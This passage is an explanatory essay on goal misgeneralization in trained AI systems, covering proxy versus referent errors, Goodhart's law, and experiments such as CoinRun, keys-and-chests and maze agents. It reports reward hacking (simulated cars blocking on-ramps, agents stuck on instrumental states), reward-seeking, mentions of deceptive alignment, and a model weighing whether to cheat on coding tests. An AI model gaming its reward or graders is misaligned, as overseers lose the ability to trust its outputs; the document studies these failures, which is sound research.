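Such training can also produce an agent that doesn't depend on a partner. In a small, empty world with four spheres, a similar agent learned first to follow, then to remember the route after the partner had gone, and finally to discover the order on its own by trial and error. This last skill was worth learning because the partner was sometimes absent, and an agent that could only follow got little reward when alone. In the more complex worlds, an automatic curriculum made the tasks harder as the agent improved and kept its measured benefit from the partner within a fixed, high range. The resulting agent failed to solve the task in an episode without a partner. This weakens the case as an example of goal misgeneralization, a term Shah and colleagues reserve for systems capable of the intended task, because the agent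 may have been unable to find the order itself. It could still have avoided most of the penalties by standing still.

Like the duckling's goal, the agent's goal was a pointer, and whatever the partner did determined its content. But the partner had no effect on the reward, which depended only on the spheres the agent itself entered. The partner's route had accompanied the right order throughout training, as early departure had accompanied punctual parcels, so under the definitions, this misplaced pointer is a proxy error.

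## How a goal comes to track a correlate

Copying its partner worked for the agent during training because the partner was scripted with the right order. Most correlations in a training environment have a cause like this, and the cause determines when the correlation will fail. Hubinger and colleagues use causes to classify what they call *proxy alignment*, where a system scores well in training because its goal correlates with what training rewards.

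### Sweeping, vacuuming and mopping

Picture a task as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that raising the first raises the second. A proxy can earn high reward if arrows lead from some quantity X both to the system's goal and to the rewarded objective. X may also be one of those two things itself. Here are three diagrams for cleaning robots whose reward depends on clean floors:

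sweeping → clean floor

clean floor → dust in the vacuum cleaner

smell of soap ← mopping → clean floor

The first diagram shows *side-effect alignment*, in which the goal causes the objective. The robot's goal is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well. If it later finds a way to make the floor dusty again, such as scattering what it has just swept up, it will do so in order to sweep again. Short routes and early departures have the same structure, since both tend to make parcels arrive on time.

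In *instrumental alignment*, a system pursues the training objective because doing so helps it achieve its own goal. Suppose a robot is trained to clean floors, but its goal is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor in training because the floor is the easiest source of dust. In a home with potted plants, vacuuming the soil may be quicker, in which case the robot would leave the floor dirty.

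In the general case, the intended outcome and its correlate share a separate common ancestor, which causes both. The paper's diagram of this case doesn't include a robot, but a robot can illustrate it. Suppose a robot is meant to keep the floor clean, but its goal is the smell of soap. Mopping produces both, so the robot mops until it finds an open bottle of soap, which provides the smell without cleaning the floor.

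In *approximate alignment*, by contrast, the system has the right goal, but its network represents that goal imprecisely. For example, a robot might aim at clean floors with a concept of cleanliness too coarse to distinguish a dusty floor from a dull one. Hubinger and colleagues expect a larger network to reduce this kind of error. A larger network would not help the sweeping robot, because it may already represent the number of sweeps perfectly.

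The paper also describes *suboptimality alignment*, in which good behaviour depends on a mistake. A robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist may clean a room if it believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. It stops cleaning when it learns that the dirt still exists.

### Why training may favour a proxy

A proxy can save computation. A system that cares only about the final objective has to work out, each time it acts, which intermediate things promote that objective. Training can do this work in advance by making those things goals. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes much less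 computation, which leaves more for finding better plans. This saving can outweigh the proxy's imperfect correlation with the objective. More complex environments increase the saving and also contain more proxies.

Proxies can also be shorter to describe than the right goal. Many more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data, so some of the wrong ones are probably simpler. An early human would have needed an inborn model of DNA to care about their genes, because nothing in their surroundings revealed it. A goal such as food refers to things humans could already sense.

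Finally, training can reach a proxy before it reaches the intended goal. Training algorithms change a system in small steps, and each step has to improve performance given what the system can already do. To pursue sweeping, a robot needs to know how its movements lead to swept floors. To pursue cleanliness, it also needs to know how sweeping leads to clean floors, which is useless until it can sweep. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect systems to become competent at pursuing proxies first and perhaps acquire a better goal later. Their argument is informal, and they report no experiment.

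### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

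In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude policy that only ever moves or jumps to the right got the coin in 55.50 percent, because a coin in a random place often lies in its path. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could alone explain the difference of 3.6 points. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

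Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably in the test, and higher shares helped further. If Armstrong's crude policy is a fair guide, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in only about 44.5 percent of the altered levels, so at the 2 percent share it loses about 0.9 percent of the total reward (0.02 × 0.445). Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training *can* leave a proxy goal in place when the loss is this small, though in CoinRun it mostly did not.

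The amount of variation needed depends on the task. When Shah and colleagues replicated CoinRun, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

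A further test showed that one training run can produce two different proxies. The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, and its estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor had learned to go right instead, and it ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

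### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, the proxy was perfectly correlated with the reward in training. In the same paper's keys-and-chests game, the two were less closely correlated. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

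The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it was distracted by the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reason they suggest is that keys gave the agent something to aim for more often than chests did.

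Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this proxy as a goal that gives credit for keys as well as chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with this goal fetches keys a little too early but still opens chests, so it loses little. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours and reaches the chests late, which wastes time but isn't a disaster. Whether a proxy leads to a worse result depends on what happens when a system pursues it harder.

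### A strong correlation under pressure

Suppose the delivery assistant can compare an enormous number of plans and picks one with an exceptional proxy score. Let P be a plan's score on the proxy and T its value on the intended target, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If P and T are jointly normal with correlation r, then

T = r × P + √(1 − r²) × N,

where N is random noise, independent of P, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The expected target value of a plan with proxy score p is therefore r × p.

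About one plan in a million scores above 4.75 on the proxy. With r = 0.9, a plan at that level has an expected target value of 0.9 × 4.75, or about 4.3, give or take 0.44. The firm loses about half a standard deviation compared with a plan that scored 4.75 on the target. Even with r = 0.5, the expected value is about 2.4, better than 99 percent of plans. On these assumptions, a higher proxy score means a higher expected target value as long as r is positive.

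The shortfall is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this form *regressional*, meaning that selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its errors. Although no inexact measure can avoid this, *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

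The normal distribution matters because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that a typing error adds 10 to the proxy score of one random plan in a million. The correlation across all the plans barely changes, but the mistyped plan now almost certainly has the highest score, and its expected target value is zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study such cases in general. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so further selection does harm even though the relation between them never changes. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that a correlation of 0.9 may not justify selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent, and that selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

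The mistyped plan is still an average plan, so the firm gains nothing from its search but does no worse than if it had picked at random. Results fall far below average only when the proxy overrates bad plans in particular. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected loss can then grow without limit if the proxy's errors have their heaviest tail among the plans that serve the goal worst.

### When the relation breaks

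In Manheim and Garrabrant's other variants, the relation between the measure and the goal can break down. In the *extremal* variant, selection moves into a region where the old relation doesn't hold. Among ordinary delivery plans, shorter routes are usually quicker, but the very shortest may run through pedestrian streets where vans get stuck. The relation may be different there, or it may always have been a curve that looked straight over the observed range. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal error to extrapolating beyond the data, and adds that it is harder to anticipate than regressional error because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

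The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the measure or on its causes. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything, and the robot that vacuums the potted plant likewise raises its measure without achieving the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a common cause. If informative answers tend to be long, a model of human preferences may learn to favour length, and selecting the answers it scores highly then yields longer answers that are no better. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Hubinger and colleagues count deceptive alignment as a case of this, with training performance as the measure.

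Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the breakdown into a definition of *reward hacking*. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

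J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where R is the true reward and J is the long-run amount of it that a policy earns. A merely mediocre result doesn't qualify, and neither does the pursuit of something unrelated to the true reward from the start.

In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward is short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. When the cars optimized average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs in each of five settings.

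| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Optimized for the proxy | Optimized for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts saving money first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | Uses a smaller, less reliable model of preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | – |
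| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The designers rewarded these agents for the proxy itself, so the fault is in the reward and these are not proxy errors. But an agent that had learned to pursue average speed from a flawless reward would have the same reason to block the ramps.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a correlation can be trusted. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

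true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2, the formula guarantees some true improvement only if χ² is below about 21.

### Means mistaken for ends

The keys-and-chests agent treated a means as an end. This caused only a small waste in the game, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the same error leads to the worst possible result in some environments, even though steps toward a goal are usually worth taking.

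Their example has three states. In the common state the agent earns 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the start. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

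The *value* of a state is the reward that can be expected to follow from it, compared with the average. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the big payoff comes next. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy *conflates* the two if, apart from shifting and scaling, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

with β above 0 and at most 1. Let β be 0.05. With the common state set at 0, the proxy then gives about 3.9 for the instrumental state and almost exactly 100 for the terminal state. An agent that keeps moving on collects about 1.02 of proxy reward per step. One that stops at the instrumental state collects 3.9, so the best policy for the proxy is to stay there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step. No policy can do worse. With these numbers, β only has to exceed about 0.02. The paper's theorem states that however small the minimum degree of conflation, the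 same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

This proxy would do very well on ordinary checks, because its correlation with the true reward is about 0.999 while the agent follows the right policy. The proxy is badly wrong only about the instrumental state, where the agent spends only one step in 102, so the error hardly affects the correlation. But an agent that maximizes the proxy spends all its time in that state.

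Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the environment. Some states give high reward but cannot be visited often, and others have high value and can be visited often but give a reward well below average. The keys-and-chests environment does not fully have the second property, because the keys run out. How closely a proxy of this kind matches the target therefore matters less than whether the means can be repeated more easily than the end.

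People readily produce such proxies when they judge behaviour. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) considers a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. A person comparing two short stretches of movement, neither of which reaches the treasure, will prefer the one that heads toward it. A standard method of learning rewards from such comparisons assumes that people count only the reward earned within each stretch, so it treats being near the treasure as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons cover single steps and connect all the states, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

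They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment asks the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward gives credit for each short abstention, and a cured patient leaves, the therapist can collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards will seldom fit their exact definition of conflation. They leave a general result to future work.

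In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse what happens as an agent becomes more capable when it knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They assume that maximizing an arbitrary objective would go much worse than acting at random. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over, while a superintelligent one with a random objective might rearrange the world to achieve that objective. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. Simple or random behaviour remains safe, and an agent with the right limits on its capability produces valuable results with the same proxy.

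## What decides which goal training settles on

Training never removes some goals because they lose little or no reward. Reward alone therefore cannot explain why a system ends up with one of these goals rather than another. The rest of the explanation is the training algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Researchers understand this bias poorly, and they disagree about how much it depends on the course of a particular training run.

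### Simplicity or the order of learning

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes two possible worlds. With *low path dependence*, similar training runs all end at essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data, whatever happened early on. With *high path dependence*, they can end at very different solutions, depending on which abilities had to exist before others could form and how much reward each intermediate step gained. Hubinger treats the two as ends of a continuum, and in 2022 he leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

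Evidence is mixed on whether the route training takes affects which solution a network learns. When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data, the resulting versions sometimes behaved alike on new tasks and sometimes differed completely, which suggests that the route matters. *Grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm, points the other way. Another line of work compared how likely training is to find a given solution with how likely that solution is among randomly drawn networks that perform well. The probabilities were similar, which also suggests that the route has little effect.

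The delivery assistant's likely proxy errors differ between the two worlds. Under low path dependence, the goal of short routes should disappear if training goes on long enough, because it loses 40 good marks in 1,000. Early departure fits every mark, and it is simpler than punctuality because it is a single number that the assistant can read off the plan, while punctuality depends on traffic, parking and much else. Training should therefore settle on early departure in run after run. Under high path dependence, an assistant that learned to prefer short routes first might keep that goal and add exceptions for schools and markets. Training would then settle on early departure only in runs where it became useful before the assistant could predict arrival times.

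Referent errors would differ too. If simplicity decides the referent, training favours the target that is shortest to specify in concepts the system already has, so all assistants trained in the same way should have the same referent. A firm that found the referent in one assistant would know it for all of them. Under high path dependence, the referent depends on which concepts were available when the pointer formed. A language model is trained on text about people's wishes long before anyone scores its delivery plans, so its pointer might attach to those wishes and stay there, since no training case penalises that target. But two assistants trained on the same 1,000 tasks could end up with different referents, so inspecting one would not show whether the other had a referent error.

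In one maze experiment, an agent first learned a simple proxy, which further training replaced with a better goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to find cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. With each stage, its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell and the estimated complexity of its policy rose. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that an agent would competently pursue a proxy before learning a better goal. Heading for the corner lost reward in many episodes, so further training could remove this behavior.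 If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have been competent but would have had a proxy error.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Hubinger illustrates a consistent bias with an example from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher. A classifier learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colours are swapped, he says, it always classifies by colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a maze. Their agent learned to reach a yellow line and, given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, generally went to the gem.

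Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They shrank the mazes to 5 by 5, removed dead ends and used pure colours, which cut a training run from 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes. For each experiment, they trained 100 agents, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and its training mazes, and then tested each agent on 1,000 mazes. An agent pursuing one object sometimes steps on the other by accident, about 20 percent of the time in these mazes, so the researchers counted an 80 percent choice rate as a full preference.

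Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still chose the gem. The cause seems to be how computers store images. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line with either grid alone. A green line looks the same as the yellow line from training in the green grid, but only the gem is bright in the red grid.

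To check this, the researchers repeated the training on plain black backgrounds and offered the agents a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of grid, though some agents didn't fit this explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

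These results put the maze agents somewhere between Hubinger's two worlds. On a black background, the red and green grids are about equally good for finding a yellow line, and which one an agent uses depends on the seed. On the original textured backgrounds, most agents treated the red line the same way, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek think is because the textures were unevenly spread across the three grids. Runs seem to settle on the same solution when one is clearly easier to find, and on different ones when two are about equally easy to find.

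The random seed could also produce rare outcomes. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If an outcome occurs in 1 run in 500, the chance of not seeing it in 100 runs is about 82 percent (0.998^100). Developers of a large model can't afford to train it hundreds of times, so they would not know whether their result was typical or an outlier. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their simplified mazes may have been too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful concept of the goal.

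Language models can also diverge, at least under unusual conditions. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. One run produced a model that professed love for the universe, another a party loyalist, and another a model that wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project. The self-chosen reward may explain much of the divergence, because a small early drift in the model's character also changes the ratings that train it, which would not happen with a fixed grader.

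### Goals that persist and goals that block

Training for large models usually has several stages, so the order of the stages often matters, as well as luck in a single run. Brown and Young studied this with the maze agents introduced earlier, whose preferences outside training were fairly consistent. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy to reach a different red or black object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

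The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes. Under the scores that Brown and Young fitted for each agent, the chance of preferring A to B is

σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The scores correctly predicted 89.73 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Scores like these could not describe an agent with circular preferences, such as one that chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

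Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did, the reverse of what Hubinger reported for the classifier. The cross shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Brown and Young attribute the importance of shape to their use of a convolutional network, a type that had also favoured shape in earlier studies. So anyone who claims that training tends to produce the simplest goal has to specify what is simple for a given network and kind of input.

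Agents kept the values they learned in the first stage, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. For instance, when an agent that already valued crosses was given a red cross as its new goal, it learned to value red less than it would have without the earlier stage. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

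### Training as projection

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. A list φ describes an object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The value the agent places on the object is

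v = φ · Sw.

Some entries of the matrix S record how *salient* each feature is, meaning how strongly it affects learning. The others allow training on one feature to change the value of another, which the researchers had seen in their agents. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the modelled chance that the agent reaches it is σ(v).

In the model, training increases this chance, but there is also a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number τ. The two balance when v = 1/τ. Many different lists w give the goal this value. With two features they form a line, and with more they form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in higher dimensions. Every training step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, which is perpendicular to that surface, so training takes w to the nearest point on it. In geometry, this is a *projection*:

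w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

The numerator in the brackets is the value the goal still lacks. If earlier training has already supplied all of that value, the model learns nothing from the new stage.

In a two-feature example, w holds one number for "cross" and one for "red", both starting at 0. The salience of "cross" is 2, the salience of "red" is 1, and 1/τ is 10. The example ignores black.

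Suppose the goal is a red cross, so φ = (1, 1). Then Sᵀφ = (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. The goal lacks all 10 units of value, so w becomes 10/5 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). The cross shape now contributes 2 × 4 = 8 to the object's value and red contributes 1 × 2 = 2. The shape, which is more salient, received four times as much value as the color, even though both predicted reward perfectly.

If the goal is a black cross instead, φ = (2, 0) and w becomes (5, 0), so the shape carries the full value of 10. Further training on red crosses then changes nothing, because a red cross is already worth 10. If training on red crosses comes first, w starts the second stage at (4, 2). A black cross is then worth 8, which is 2 short of 10, so training adds 2/4 × (2, 0) = (1, 0), and w ends at (5, 2). The weight on red stays at 2, although nothing in the second stage was red.

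| Training | Final w | Value of cross shape | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | (5, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | (5, 2) | 10 | 2 |

Both two-stage agents trained on the same two goals and fully value each of them. But when they choose between a red object and a black one, both of a shape neither agent values, the agent that saw red crosses first chooses the red object with probability σ(2), or about 88 percent, and the other agent has no preference. The blocking is total in this example only because the numbers are simplified. In the real agents, the new feature gained less value, but it usually gained some.

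To test the method, Brown and Young added 190 agents trained with different combinations of goals and distractors (objects that earned no reward), for a total of 298. The method, which uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for every agent, predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried, including a version that used only the last training stage. When they fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Earlier goals clearly matter in these mazes, but the order in which agents learned them explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

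These results all come from one network architecture and one training algorithm, in toy mazes, with one or two stages. Each agent had only one random seed, which is a weakness given how much seeds affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. Brown and Young reply that the many closely related training histories partly substitute for repeated runs. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may fail for goals with more complicated structure.

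The experiments concern perfect proxies, because a colour or shape is a feature of the goal object rather than a step in the process that produces the reward. Applying the results to referents is therefore an analogy. If the analogy holds, a model that already pursues what people want when reinforcement learning begins is under little pressure to acquire the goal of getting good marks, because its existing goal earns nearly all the reward. Systematic mistakes by the grader would weaken this protection, because the model could then get some of the reward only by pursuing good marks.

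*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, examines how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning shapes the result. One theme is "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which an early advantage tends to grow. Soubki and colleagues show an extreme case in a simulation that uses a simple table of actions instead of a network. A trait with no effect on reward became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. If no available action displayed the trait, it could not spread, however useful it might have been. A neural network is less restricted because it can apply something learned in one setting to another.

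### What variety selects for

Moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun levels made agents pursue it far more reliably, which suggests that varied training is a good defence against proxies, but it could also encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

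The reason is that training spreads a fixed amount of practice across all the towns. If the delivery firm can run 10,000 training tasks in 10 towns, the assistant gets 1,000 in each, which is plenty to learn local habits such as avoiding a certain ring road. With 1,000 towns, it gets 10 in each, so a habit that helps in only one town has at most 10 chances to earn reward. Working out what the dispatcher will mark as good helps in every town, so it has 10,000 chances in either case. Habits that help in some towns and do harm in others fare even worse than local habits, because their gains and losses cancel out.

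*Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis based on a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. When the starting probability of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor. One commenter on *Physics of RL* summarized the hypothesis by saying that reward-seeking wins if it transfers between environments more easily than the model can learn local skills.

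Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of punctuality, which matters in all 1,000 towns. Adding towns should therefore weaken local habits without making the assistant care more about marks than about parcels. But if the assistant also has to write software and answer medical questions, punctuality becomes a local goal, useful in only one kind of task, while "whatever the grader rewards" and "whatever the person who set the task wants" both apply to every task. Varying the kind of task therefore favours pointer goals over built-in ones, but does not by itself determine what the pointer refers to.

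There are also more than two candidate goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that fit training as well as possible, and argues that reward-seeking has no special advantage over the others. The post adds that aligned motivations can fit almost as well with suitable training techniques.

Predictable grader mistakes give the pursuit of approval an advantage over the pursuit of what people want, which could decide the goal training settles on. More varied training does not reduce this advantage if every new kind of task comes with its own predictable mistakes. Varied training might therefore remove the proxies that fail in some environments but still favour a wrong referent that succeeds in all of them.

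This combined effect appears to be untested. Apollo Research verified the decomposition on several training set-ups and models, which supports its account of how traits spread but does not show that variety replaces proxy errors with referent errors. Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking at all. Apollo Research reports an increase during training, based on the o3 experiments mentioned earlier. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training, whereas a test of the prediction would compare narrow and varied training that used the same amount of computing power.

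Such a test would also have to measure more than good behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) separates reward-seeking from reward hacking with the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by writing the expected test results into its program. The model reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it solves the task properly. It is seeking reward, but its output is what the developers wanted. A count of failures would therefore not distinguish it from a model whose goal was a working program.

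## Whether these are two errors or one

There would be no need to distinguish referent errors from proxy errors if they were the same failure described in two ways. A version of this question came up around April 2025 in *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has kept since 2019.

Byrnes had divided failures into those where a system did the wrong thing and got rewarded anyway, and those where it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. A commenter called Towards_Keeperhood replied that most people underestimate how many wrong reasons there are, and distinguished two sources of them. The first is that the reward is sometimes not defined outside training. If a customer was at home in all 1,000 of the delivery assistant's training tasks, the marks don't determine whether a parcel counts as delivered when it reaches the address or the customer.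 The second is that the system may care about any of several links in the chain of events that produces the reward. The commenter's examples include the press of a reward button and a person's belief that the system did well.

Byrnes had grouped both errors under ambiguity in the reward signal. The choice of link also matters only in new situations, where links that always occurred together in training no longer do.

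This is true, but it only explains when the problem starts. A single training task in which nobody is home would settle what counts as a delivery, provided the dispatcher knows which answer the owners want. But a task in which a bridge is closed without the dispatcher knowing would reward the assistant for pursuing the dispatcher's belief.

The commenter also mentioned a goal that avoids the problem of undefined reward, which is to fulfil whatever people would want if they knew more and thought longer. This is simpler to specify than human values, because the system can work out the details by observing people. But it is a pointer goal, and it could still pick out people's approval instead of their wishes.

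The commenter's division doesn't exactly match the one between proxy and referent errors. Under the definitions used here, an assistant that settles on addresses when the owners meant customers makes a proxy error, because the dispatcher marks each plan before any parcel reaches an address.

### The case for one error

Anything that correlates with the intended target is itself a possible target. One can describe the CoinRun agent as following a feature that used to accompany the coin, which is a proxy error, or as tracking the right-hand wall very accurately, which is a referent error. One can also redescribe a referent error as a proxy error, since the dispatcher's belief is an unusually good correlate of parcels arriving on time. If both descriptions fit every case, the choice between them seems to be a matter of taste.

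The way training works appears to support this. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that selecting agents for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. The maze in which every door was red is an example. The feature's causal role makes no difference to that selection. The definition of goal-environment ambiguity also includes no condition about what produces the reward.

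In both cases, the system makes no mistake by its own standards. Byrnes says that Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, dislikes the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests otherwise, and a few people have tried to replace it with "malgeneralization". From the designers' point of view, an assistant that pursues short routes and one that pursues good marks have both learned the wrong goal.

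### What ties the target to the goal

The argument does show that we can't tell the two errors apart by how accurately an assistant pursues its target, since it can pursue short routes as accurately as marks. But the errors differ in why the learned target matched the intended one. The dispatcher's belief matched punctual parcels because the dispatcher was trying to judge punctuality and had the information to do so, whereas short routes matched them because of the town's streets and traffic.

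This tie depends on the training process as well as the system, so the same goal can be a referent error under one process and a proxy error under another. Suppose the firm stops using the dispatcher's marks and computes the reward from delivery receipts, but the dispatcher still reads the plans. An assistant that was pursuing the dispatcher's belief still pursues it, but the belief is no longer a link in the reward process, so the referent error has become a proxy error. The change is substantive because the assistant now loses reward when the dispatcher is mistaken.

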